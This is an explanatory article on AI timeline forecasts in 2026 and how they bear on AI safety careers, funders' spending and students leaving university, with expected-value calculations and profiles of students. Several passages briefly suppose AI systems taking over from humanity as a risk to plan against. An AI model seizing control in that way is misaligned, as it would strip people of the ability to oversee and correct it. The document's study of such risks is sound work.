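# Acting on short AI timelines: costs and benefits for AI safety careers and spending

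## AI timelines and what counts as an urgent choice

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. It takes the form of a probability distribution over possible dates, some near and some decades away. Timelines matter to people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, and to the people who fund it, because much of the work they could do takes years to produce results and may be of little use if those results come too late.

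Many people working on AI safety now believe advanced AI is only a few years away. Some have left university early or worked unsustainable hours. Funders have spent money quickly with little vetting, and forecasters have warned the public that advanced AI could arrive by dates in the near future. Whether these choices were wise depends partly on when it does arrive, which nobody knows yet.

Most timelines concern one of two capability levels. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though each forecaster defines it slightly differently. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives three examples of what he means by the term: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable,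 and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because people would mostly want their plans to produce results before AI reaches it. The examples could come true years apart, so even careful forecasters may disagree about which year transformative AI arrived.

"Short timelines" now usually means a belief that AGI or transformative AI will probably arrive within about five years. The policy researcher Helen Toner, whom Ord cites, says that before ChatGPT a short timeline meant 10 to 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30.

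### Mode, median and 80% interval

Ord's main example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". As of March 2026, his single most likely year (the mode) was 2028, and his median, the date by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a 10% chance of arrival before that range and 10% after it.

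These figures differ because AI cannot arrive earlier than the present but could take many decades. This gives the distribution a long right tail, which makes the median later than the most likely year. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by the year he thought most likely.

In March, "Kokotajlo thinks 2028" and "Kokotajlo thinks 2030" were both fair reports, but each left out most of what he believed. Ord suspects that much of the public disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. He also points out that a listener who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five. He recommends holding what he calls broad timelines, a distribution that gives substantial probability both to the next few years and to several decades from now.

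### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Kokotajlo's March curve is already out of date, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, released on 5 November 2026. Four researchers from METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, used mainly as an assistant to human researchers.

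Five days later the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's guess that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up to calculate that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who had the group's most aggressive model-based forecast, had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4%.

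The forecasts that followed concern two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached roughly when an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than keep the best human team in the world without any AI. All the authors now expect this in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. This second milestone is close to the one in Kokotajlo's March curve.

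They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which ideas to pursue, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Extending staff members' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. Much of the input comes from a single company, so the agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it may seem. The group also says it published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though it doubts any would overturn the main conclusion.

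METR's evidence calls for caution. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR's researchers add that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. Later in November, OpenAI published richer data on its own research and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This makes a general acceleration across the industry much harder to infer, though it does not refute METR, because the two companies could differ.

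Other forecasters have changed their estimates less, or started from different ones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the shift towards earlier dates, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as an example of someone with long timelines.

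| Forecaster | Date of forecast or report | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, as thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
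| Shane Legg, in Inc. Russia | November 2026 | AGI, with no definition given | 65% by 2028 |
| Toby Ord, in Forethought | March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, in Forethought | March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. A company could automate its own research some time before anyone outside it noticed a doubling in the world's rate of technological progress, so forecasts of 2027 for the first and 2038 for the second do not directly contradict each other. But the definitions don't explain all of the difference. Ord's interval leaves only about a 10% chance of transformative AI before 2029. Someone who gives even odds that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028 could agree with him only if they expected a long delay between that AI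 and its effects, and the AI Futures Project does not expect one.

The most alarming statements of November fall outside even this range. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones called the prospect of an overthrow that soon an outlier. Most people in the AI safety community still thought such extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

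### How forecasts have moved

Over the longer run, most forecasts have moved earlier. Ord reproduces a graph from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, in which the average forecast time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Academic AI researchers shortened their forecasts by about 30% between surveys in 2022 and 2023, although their combined 80% intervals still ran from years to centuries.

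Individual forecasters' timelines have shifted less steadily. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027, which gave AI 2027 its name. By the time he was co-writing the scenario, his median had moved later. Erdil's moved earlier after 2023, so their forecasts became somewhat closer.

On 2 April 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo reversed course and moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become only "slightly shorter" and that the group was more confident in them because its methods had improved. In the November revision,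 less than three months later, Eli Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of one report.

People can revise their timelines without new evidence. In the forum discussion *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), another forecaster compared their views with those of Kokotajlo and Lifland, then rechecked their own numbers and corrected the comparison. They had moved to slightly longer timelines mostly by thinking harder, and remarked that their views were not very stable on reflection. People deciding on a career revise their timelines in the same way. One Harvard student who wanted to work on AI safety had a median AGI timeline of 20 years as a freshman, 3 years as a senior, and 5 years after graduation.

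The record of revisions supports humility about any single median forecast, because a choice that fits this year's median may not fit next year's. The 2026 revisions should not be read as a trend that will make the next forecast earlier still, since a forecaster who expected that should already have moved their median earlier.

### Five kinds of urgent choice

A choice is urgent if someone gives up later benefits for earlier results because they think little time remains. Working on AI safety is not urgent in this sense, and neither is taking a job at 22 that would have been the best option anyway. As a rough test, a choice is not urgent if the person would still make it if they were confident that transformative AI was 30 years away.

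Five kinds of choice often fail that test:

- **Cutting education short.** A student leaves a degree, or skips a doctorate, to start direct work sooner. The student gives up training and credentials, and perhaps the chance to find out what they are good at.
- **Overwork.** People keep up hours they could not sustain for a whole career, on the theory that the career will be short.
- **A high spending rate.** The spending rate is the share of a funder's capital that it gives away in a year. Money spent now cannot earn returns or wait for better projects.
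- **Quick grants.** A funder decides in days or weeks with little vetting, and accepts more mistakes in exchange for speed.
- **Public warnings with near dates.** A named year gets attention. If the year passes quietly, the people who named it may lose credibility, and so may others who work on the same problem.

People often make these choices together, since someone who expects AGI in three years has a reason to make several at once. The choices still need separate treatment because they can harm different people. A student who drops out bears most of the loss personally, whereas a mistaken public warning can harm colleagues who never agreed with it.

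### Judging a choice before the date is known

Waiting to see whether AI arrives early would be a poor way to judge an urgent choice, even if there were time to do it. Ord calculates that someone who held exactly Kokotajlo's distribution in March 2026 would have seen a 28% chance of AI arriving during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. A choice that helps only in that case would therefore look unnecessary about seven times in ten, but it could still be right. People take burdensome precautions against risks far smaller than 28%, and they are not foolish when the disaster doesn't happen.

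A bad decision can also look right in hindsight because of luck. A student who drops out because a friend sounded worried, with no plan for what to do next, has made a bad decision even if transformative AI arrives the following year. The quality of a decision depends on what the person knew or could easily have found out, and on whether they considered the harm of being wrong about the date.

This distinction can become an excuse, since anyone defending a failed bet can call it a good decision with bad luck. In gambling or insurance, luck averages out over many rounds, but transformative AI will arrive at most once. The best check available is evidence that doesn't depend on when it arrives. For example, evaluators can learn what a quick grant produced, or whether a researcher's work held up after a year of 70-hour weeks, well before anyone knows whether the hurry was justified.

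Reversibility also matters. A student on a leave of absence can usually go back, but a funder cannot spend the same money twice, and someone who burns out may lose years. When median forecasts move by three years in three months, being able to change course is valuable. But waiting can also cause permanent losses, because if AI arrives early, nobody can go back and do the research that should have come first. By Mowshowitz's rule, a plan is bad if it assumes more time than there may be, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback.

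Since no one knows when transformative AI will arrive, each kind of choice needs to be judged in three cases: early arrival (by the end of 2028), middle arrival (2029 to 2035) and late arrival (after 2035). Forecasters would weight these cases very differently. Kokotajlo's March distribution, if his milestone counts as transformative AI, gives roughly 28% to early arrival, 35–48% to middle arrival and the remainder to late arrival. Ord's figures give a little under 10% to early arrival and more than half to late arrival. The AI Futures Project's November forecast puts at least 35–65% on early arrival, if AI that outperforms top experts counts as transformative. A choice that does well only in the early case could therefore be a sensible bet under the November forecast but a poor one under Ord's.

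## How the time left changes what a plan is worth

The sooner someone expects transformative AI, the less they should count on a plan that takes years to produce results.

Suppose a slow plan needs *d* years before it does any good, and let S(*d*) be the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by then. If the plan would be worth V with unlimited time, and nothing if AI arrives first, its expected value is V × S(*d*). A plan that takes effect within weeks keeps nearly all of its value, so the slow plan is better only when its V is more than about 1/S(*d*) times that of the quick plan.

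In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real effect. The author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for publication, and then people need another year or more to read and act on it. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within those five years. S(5) is then 80%, so the book keeps 80% of its value and has to be 1.25 times as good as the quick option. Someone who gave a 50% chance over the same period would need it to be twice as good.

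The required factor varies widely between the forecasts that people made in 2026.

| Forecast | When the plan pays off | S(*d*) | How many times better than a quick plan it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | After 3 years | 90% | 1.1 |
| Ord, March 2026 | After 5 years | 80% | 1.25 |
| Ord, March 2026 | 2038 | 50% | 2 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | January 2029 | 72% | 1.4 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | January 2033 | 37% | 2.7 |
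| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | January 2037 | 24% | 4.2 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Start of 2028 | 35–65% | 1.5–2.9 |

On Ord's figures, a plan that takes 12 years needs to be only twice as good as a quick one to be equally worthwhile. Under the November forecast, a plan that takes little more than a year may need to be almost three times as good, if AI that outperforms top experts counts as transformative.

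The calculation is deliberately crude. Many slow plans do some good along the way, as when a new organisation trains useful people in its first year. For those plans, each year's benefit should be multiplied by the chance that AI has not arrived by that year, which makes the overall discount smaller. Some of a plan's value may also survive the arrival of AI. Ord expects transformative AI to disrupt plans that mature afterwards, but not necessarily to make them worthless. If a plan kept a quarter of its value, someone who saw even odds of AI arriving before it matured would need it to be 1.6 times as good as the quick option. If the quick plan itself takes a year or two, its value should be discounted too.

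### Ord's books

Ord used to give the risk of being too late much more weight than he does now. He hesitated before writing *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. There turned out to be time, and he says many people who work on the largest risks have told him the book inspired them to do so. After it was published, he decided against writing another for the same reason. He now believes he overrated that argument, although he accepts a 1 in 5 chance that he would regret starting a new book.

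*The Precipice* is only one success, and books that came too late get little attention. The case for a second book depends on the arithmetic, and therefore on Ord's forecast. A reader who accepted the November forecast could follow his reasoning and decide not to write one.

Ord also guesses, more generally, that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time once they take timelines into account. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, which is more than enough to outweigh a factor of 1.25 or even 2. He has no data on how often this happens. On Kokotajlo's March figures, a plan that takes ten years would need to be roughly four times as good as a quick one, and far fewer plans would meet that standard.

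### Leverage

A successful plan may do much more good if AI arrives at one date than at another, which the calculation so far has left out. Leverage is how much one unit of work or money improves the outcome, given a particular arrival date. To decide which date to aim at, a person should multiply the probability of each date by the leverage they would have if AI arrived then.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares leverage in three scenarios, in which AI companies fully automate their own research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It considers two types of work. Reducing the risk of an AI takeover does more good if the future without one would go well. Improving that future, for example by making it harder for a small group to seize power with AI's help, only matters if no takeover happens.

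To estimate how well the future would go without a takeover, each of them guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them together:

- fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly all of the world's resources;
- no other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a war between great powers, does lasting damage to civilisation;
- enough of the people with power have good enough values;
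- those people can reflect on their values and cooperate with others who disagree.

For 2027, Taylor's result was 0.21 and MacAskill's was 0.044. Most of this gap comes from the third item, to which she gave 57% and he gave 16%. But what matters for choosing a date is the ratio between scenarios, and there they were closer. Taylor's figures made the future 29% better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and MacAskill's made it 54% better. Both of them rated 2045 well below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by then. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, whereas the published total is 0.14. Correcting this would reduce her gap between 2035 and 2045 from 93% to about 75%.)

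Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as reducing it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario, before accounting for how likely each scenario is. For someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the equivalent reduction in the 2027 scenario would be about 2.6 to 3 points.

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately have more leverage if AI arrives early. They reach a different conclusion for funders, who will struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well if AI arrives by 2027, because skilled people will be scarce and nobody will have time to train staff or build organisations. If AI arrives later, funders might also be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour that humans still control. For work on improving the future in other ways, they tentatively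 favour scenarios in which AI arrives more than ten years from now.

These figures are too fragile to plan a career around. Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Even so, a high risk in the early scenario does not by itself show that work aimed at it does the most good.

### The case for aiming at early arrival

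In the 2026 post *What timelines to act on*, Delaney collects arguments on both sides and does not claim to know how they balance.

One reason to plan for early arrival is that if AI arrives soon, few people will have had the chance to work on its safety, so each person's work counts for more. Delaney adds that most of the world does not take a near-term acceleration seriously, which gives unusual influence to the people who do. Ord agrees that this neglect matters, and thinks it sometimes outweighs the risk that a slow project will finish too late. Taylor and MacAskill expect governments and other philanthropists to do more of the work if they have longer to notice the problem.

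However, a topic can be neglected by the world but crowded within the small field that cares about it. If most AI safety researchers are already preparing for 2028, the next researcher may find more left to do in preparing for 2040. Neglectedness is a reason to prepare for early arrival only while too few people are doing so.

Early arrival is also easier to plan for. Someone preparing for 2028 has a fair idea of which companies, technical methods and politicians will matter. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading AI companies may have gone bust, China may have built its own chip industry or invaded Taiwan, and the United States will have had two more presidential elections. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote.

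This is a good reason not to design a detailed policy in 2026 for the White House of 2036. It is a much weaker reason to avoid building resources with many uses, such as money, skilled staff or political influence. Someone can train a good researcher without knowing which company will be ahead when that researcher starts doing useful work.

Another argument for preparing for early arrival is that it keeps future choices open, which is called option value. Delaney points out that people who prepare for early arrival will have time to change plans if AI turns out to be slow, while people who wrongly prepare for late arrival will not. Taylor and MacAskill add that a research community assembled for an early deadline could later move on to other problems. However, if people spend five years preparing for early arrival before they switch, other projects will not have grown during that time.

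The last argument is that an early arrival of AI could account for most of the danger even if it is less likely than a later one. Imagine someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance and thinks it would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, compared with 5% for a later arrival. The early case then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and the later case 4. Delaney notes that this reasoning suits people who think the overall risk is fairly low. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely could instead focus on a later arrival, where work could make more difference if an early one would almost certainly end badly whatever anyone did.

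### The case for aiming at late arrival

Many people in AI safety are early in their careers. Delaney expects them to be more senior and influential if advanced AI takes longer to arrive, so they could achieve more in that case. This is the argument from career capital, which means the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make later work more effective. The same argument is the reason for the usual advice to finish a degree.

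But other people gain experience too. A junior researcher who would be one of a few hundred specialists today might be one of many thousands in 2040, and better-funded institutions may by then have solved the problems the researcher trained to work on. Career capital is a strong reason to wait only if a person's abilities will grow faster than the need for them shrinks.

Whole fields can grow as well. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance, a term Ord did not know. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which now has more than 10,000 members who pledge part of their income to effective charities. Ord believes that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

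Both efforts took more than a few years to grow, and counting only their first three years would have missed most of their value. They are also famous successes. Many attempts to start a field or a movement fail, so the expected result of a typical attempt is a better guide to whether to try. Still, a project with a small chance of growing a thousandfold can be worthwhile even after a very large timing discount.

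Politics may also become more favourable to AI regulation. Delaney suggests that if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety rules, advocates may do better to plan for its successors. Ord thinks double-digit unemployment caused by AI could make voters far more willing to regulate it by 2035.

Taylor and MacAskill think AI safety advocates may have less contact later with the people building AI systems, even if the public is more receptive by then. Many people in AI safety now work at the leading AI companies or alongside them, and may be able to get new ideas adopted quickly. They would probably lose much of that access if a government took over AI development, and even more if the leading projects moved to China.

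### Work that cannot wait

A popular, simpler version of the option value argument is that people should start now with the work that helps if AI arrives early, and postpone the work that helps if it arrives late. Then nobody will have wasted effort preparing for a late arrival if AI comes early, and there will still be time for the other work if it doesn't.

Some work can wait. For example, a team might need only a year to answer a policy question that will matter only if AI arrives in the 2040s. Waiting until 2035 would lose almost nothing, and the team would know more about the situation by then. Delay is a bigger problem for serial work, whose steps must follow one another, so that extra people or money cannot shorten it much. If a serial plan takes 20 years, starting it five years late means finishing five years late, even if AI turns out to be decades away.

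tsvibt, in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, puts numbers on this delay. Starting a plan *n* years earlier reduces the chance of catastrophe by about *f* × *n*, where *f* is the yearly probability that the catastrophe would otherwise happen around the time the plan would finish. Someone deciding whether to postpone a 20-year plan should therefore look at the chance of AI arriving about 20 years from now. The chance that it arrives next year hardly affects the cost of the delay, because the plan would be too late either way.

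The main example is a plan to enhance human intelligence with technology and then have the enhanced people work out how to make AGI safe. In the model, success is impossible for the first 20 years after the technology exists, and ten stages of research then follow, each taking two years on average. Each year, there is also a 5% chance that AGI destroys the world. Under these assumptions, creating the technology in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points, and creating it in 5 years instead of 15 lowers it by 4.2 points.

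On the same assumptions, the plan has only about a 10% chance of finishing in time, even if the technology is ready in five years. A five-year delay would still cut that chance by more than a fifth, and no amount of effort at the end could make up the loss.

In this example, the early start is more valuable when timelines are longer. At a 5% yearly risk, having the technology ready in 10 years instead of 15 saves 1.8 percentage points. At 3%, it saves 3.1 points, because the plan is more likely to finish before a catastrophe. The absolute figures are optimistic because the model assumes that the enhanced people would eventually succeed and that nothing else would prevent the catastrophe. The loss from delay doesn't depend on those assumptions being exactly right.

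Work that compounds has a similar problem. Taylor and MacAskill report that the effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If recruiters and mentors drive that growth and all of them stop for five years, the community will be between 1.6 and 3 times smaller at every later date than it would have been, unless it then grows faster than before or its growth was going to level off anyway. For this reason, Forethought rejects the idea that people can postpone all late-arrival work without losing anything.

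Ord made the original version of this argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like or how to prevent it. Someone who spends a decade on a specific AI safety problem may discover that it was the wrong problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought specific research done too early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

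But he argued that several kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Changing a movement's direction helps more before it has gone far in the wrong one. Education is useful for more years if it comes at the start of a career. Money can earn returns, and an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. He warned, though, that a movement that grows too fast could lose its values or collapse.

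His remaining reason, and the one he was least sure about, was what he called serial depth, the need to finish each stage of a long research project before starting the next. Examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years was usually enough, but he did not know whether deep research needed longer. tsvibt's model assumes that research has ten stages, so it does not settle the question.

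In 2014, experts in one survey gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and the leading AI researchers among them gave 2050. Ord therefore advised people to spend the next decade mainly on setting direction, building skills and growing the movement, and to leave most of the specific research for later. That decade has now passed, and someone who expects AI within three years can follow the same principles and conclude that they should do direct work now. Someone who expects it in 2045 is in roughly the same position as Ord was in 2014.

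### Why a community should spread its bets

Individuals usually have to choose between short-term and long-term work, such as advising a government on next month's AI release or founding a research field for the 2040s. A community of several thousand people can do both, and it has good reason to, even if all of its members hold the same forecast.

Work on a neglected problem has diminishing returns, because the first few people will probably find the easiest improvements and leave less for the thousandth to do. If everyone concludes that the same AI arrival date deserves the most attention, they will all do the same work and almost no one will prepare for the other dates.

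*Which questions can't we punt* uses the common assumption that returns to research are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the total work on a problem adds the same amount of value. The marginal value of extra work is then inversely proportional to the work already done, which makes the best division of work between projects easy to calculate. If there is a 50% chance that later work by AI systems will make a project unnecessary, a community should put half as much total work into it as into an equally important project without that risk.

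The same rule works for arrival dates. Suppose a community gives early arrival a 30% chance and thinks its work would be equally useful in either case. It should put 30% of its effort into preparing for early arrival and 70% into the rest. If work aimed at early arrival had twice the leverage, the early share would rise to about 46%. Under this rule, higher leverage increases the share but never justifies putting everything into one case.

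People can prepare for different arrival dates for advanced AI, depending on what they are able to do. Delaney thinks people at the leading AI companies and in important government jobs should focus more on very early arrival, and secondary school students on later arrival, even if they all agree on the probabilities. Taylor and MacAskill give examples of projects that suit different dates. Detailed plans that rely on existing safety techniques are most useful if advanced AI comes soon. Supporting candidates for junior political office makes more sense if the candidates will have time to reach higher office, and building an AI safety community in China will probably take many years.

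The choice of technical research also depends on how much time is left. In a comment on the 2022 post *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, one researcher said that with 5 years left they would improve the most promising existing methods, even though those methods have flaws. With 10 years they would look for new concepts, and with 20 they would put more effort into mentoring and building the field. The post itself, by a policy researcher then at OpenAI, argued that most necessary actions, such as improving risk assessment and getting competent people into government, hardly depend on timelines. Such work belongs in almost any portfolio, so timelines mainly affect what to add to it.

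A portfolio should also change as other people change theirs. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that, all else being equal, people should favour earlier work and risks that might come early, partly because more people would be working on the later ones. He suspected that the field was investing too little in the possibility of AI arriving soon, which was unlikely but would leave no later chance to prepare. In 2026 Ord worries that the field may now be investing too much in that possibility. Both could be right, because the best use of the next person's time depends on what everyone else is doing.

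Ord distinguishes hedging against the early arrival of advanced AI from betting on it. A community hedges when it gives early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. It bets when it acts as if early arrival were the only case that mattered. Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society hedge too little, and that people who already work on advanced AI hedge strongly and may have started to bet.

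He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what the field is working on. His main evidence is that he sees many more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. But public appeals are a poor guide to how people spend their time, especially since someone building an institution over ten years has little reason to make urgent appeals. Counting projects and staff by the timelines their work is aimed at would give much better evidence.

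Even a perfect count can't be interpreted without a forecast. Suppose half of the field's work turned out to be useful only if AI arrives by the end of 2028. For someone who gives early arrival a 50% chance, this even split needs no special justification. For someone who gives it 10%, close to Ord's figure in March, the same split makes sense under the logarithmic rule only if an hour of early-arrival work does nine times as much good if AI arrives by then as an hour of other work does if it doesn't.

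## Leaving university early and skipping doctorates

A student who expects transformative AI within a few years must soon decide whether to stop studying and start working. An undergraduate with two years left could spend them on AI safety research instead, and someone considering a doctorate could skip about five years of training. Whether either choice makes sense depends on how much working time the student will have afterwards.

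### Students who left, and one who stayed

The best-known student to leave is Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023. She told Forbes in August 2025, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI" (Landymore, *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*). She thought the way companies were working towards AGI would most likely result in human extinction. By then she was a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to return to MIT.

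Blair has stayed in the field. Her posts on the forum LessWrong include issues of two AI safety newsletters, the latest from April 2026, and a post about a demonstration for congressional staff. This is a good result for someone who left partway through a degree, although nobody can know what she would have done with one. She also went into writing, where employers can judge applicants by samples of their work.

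Nikola Jurković, who was active in Harvard's AI safety club, reasoned in a similar way but graduated. He told Forbes that AGI was perhaps four years away, and that each year at college was a year taken out of a short career. He stayed because, as an international student, he would have found it much harder to remain in the United States without a degree. He thinks he would otherwise probably have left by his third year.

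Instead, he made the degree take up less of his time. He ruled out majoring in computer science or statistics, because both had demanding requirements that seemed mostly irrelevant to AI safety, and designed his own course of study through a Harvard department that allows this. He took linear algebra and introductory statistics but avoided most other courses with long problem sets. He estimates that his choice of major gave him hundreds of extra hours for AI safety, which he spent on supervised research, part-time work and building the student community. He now thinks he went slightly too far, because his work sometimes needs more advanced statistics than he learned.

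At 40 hours a week, 500 hours is about three months of full-time work. That is much less than he would have gained by leaving two years early, but he kept the degree and missed only a few courses he now wishes he had taken.

Over three years, Jurković counts about 10 students in Boston who dropped out or took leave because of AGI. More than 100 students there are considering work on AI safety, so leaving is uncommon even in what he thinks may be the world's most successful community of its kind. His count doesn't separate dropouts from students on leave, and he doesn't say how these students have fared.

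Published cases probably make leaving look safer than it is. Journalists can easily find a former student who works at a well-known nonprofit, and that person has little reason to avoid an interview. Someone who left, spent a year applying for jobs and moved back in with their parents is much less likely to appear in the press. Blair's experience shows that leaving can work, but it is almost no evidence of how often it does.

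Students who write about the decision before making it often have vaguer plans. Kuperman (2025), a computer science student due to graduate in 2028, wrote in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI* that he was considering dropping out. He feared that AI would ruin the job market he was training for and doubted that he could become an exceptional AI researcher. In the forum thread *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, a 19-year-old mathematics student in Europe considered learning a manual trade and enjoying the next two or three years.

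These students were worried mainly about their own prospects, rather than about reducing the danger before AI arrives. One person who replied in *Should i drop uni, because of AI?* had left a master's course because of AI but advised the student not to do the same. They didn't regret leaving, but they already had a bachelor's degree and had not left to improve their own life.

A student should also check what a forecast predicts before giving up a degree because of it. Kuperman cited a Metaculus forecast with a median date of 2030 for AGI. Another forum user replied that the question would resolve once an AI passed four tests, none of which required it to remember things long-term or act coherently over several weeks. An AI could therefore pass all four and still be unable to replace an office manager.

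### When two more years of study pay off

A simple calculation shows how the value of finishing depends on the time left. Its numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose a student has two years of a degree left. If they leave now, they do one unit of useful work a year for *T* years, until transformative AI arrives or they retire. If they finish first, they work for only *T* − 2 years but do 1 + *g* units a year, where *g* is the lasting improvement that comes from finishing. Finishing produces more work in total if

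(*T* − 2)(1 + *g*) > *T*, or equivalently *T* > 2(1 + *g*)/*g*.

If finishing makes the student 15% more productive, they need about 15 years between now and the end of their useful work for the degree to be worth finishing. If it makes them 50% more productive, they need 6 years. The table shows the productivity gain needed for each end date.

| Useful work ends | Years left from the start of 2027 | Improvement needed for finishing to win |
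|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 2 | No improvement is enough |
| End of 2029 | 3 | 200% |
| End of 2031 | 5 | 67% |
| End of 2035 | 9 | 29% |
| End of 2046 | 20 | 11% |
| End of 2066 | 40 | 5% |

In the early case, the student graduates too late to use the degree. In the middle case, finishing is worthwhile only if it makes them at least 29% more productive, and the required gain is much higher if AI arrives near the start of the period. In the late case, a modest gain is enough to justify finishing.

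Because the student doesn't know the date, they have to average over the possibilities, and long careers weigh heavily in that average. Suppose they see a 50% chance of having 3 years left and a 50% chance of having 30, and finishing takes two years. They can expect 16.5 years of work if they leave and 14.5 if they finish, so finishing has to make them only 14% more productive to make up for the lost time. If they were certain of having 3 years, it would have to make them 200% more productive. A student who plans only around the most likely date could therefore leave even when staying is better on their full forecast.

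This result assumes that each year of the student's work does the same amount of good whenever AI arrives. If each year did five times as much good in the 3-year case, finishing would have to make the student 36% more productive to be worthwhile. Two students with the same forecast could therefore reasonably make different choices.

The calculation also assumes that the student starts useful work on the day they leave. If they spend the first year looking for a job or learning the basics, finishing catches up with leaving after just under 9 years instead of 15 with a 15% improvement, and after 4 years instead of 6 with a 50% improvement. Doing AI safety research half-time while enrolled changes the result by the same amount, because the student loses only one of the two years. If someone would waste a year after leaving and could do half-time research at university, leaving gains them no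 working time.

### What a degree adds

The improvement, *g*, is measured against what the student would have learned by working. Two years in a good research team might teach more than the last two years of a degree, in which case *g* would be negative and the student should leave regardless of when they expect AI to arrive. Two years of studying alone might teach less than the degree would. The evidence is too thin and indirect for a student to tell whether their own *g* is closer to 15% or 50%.

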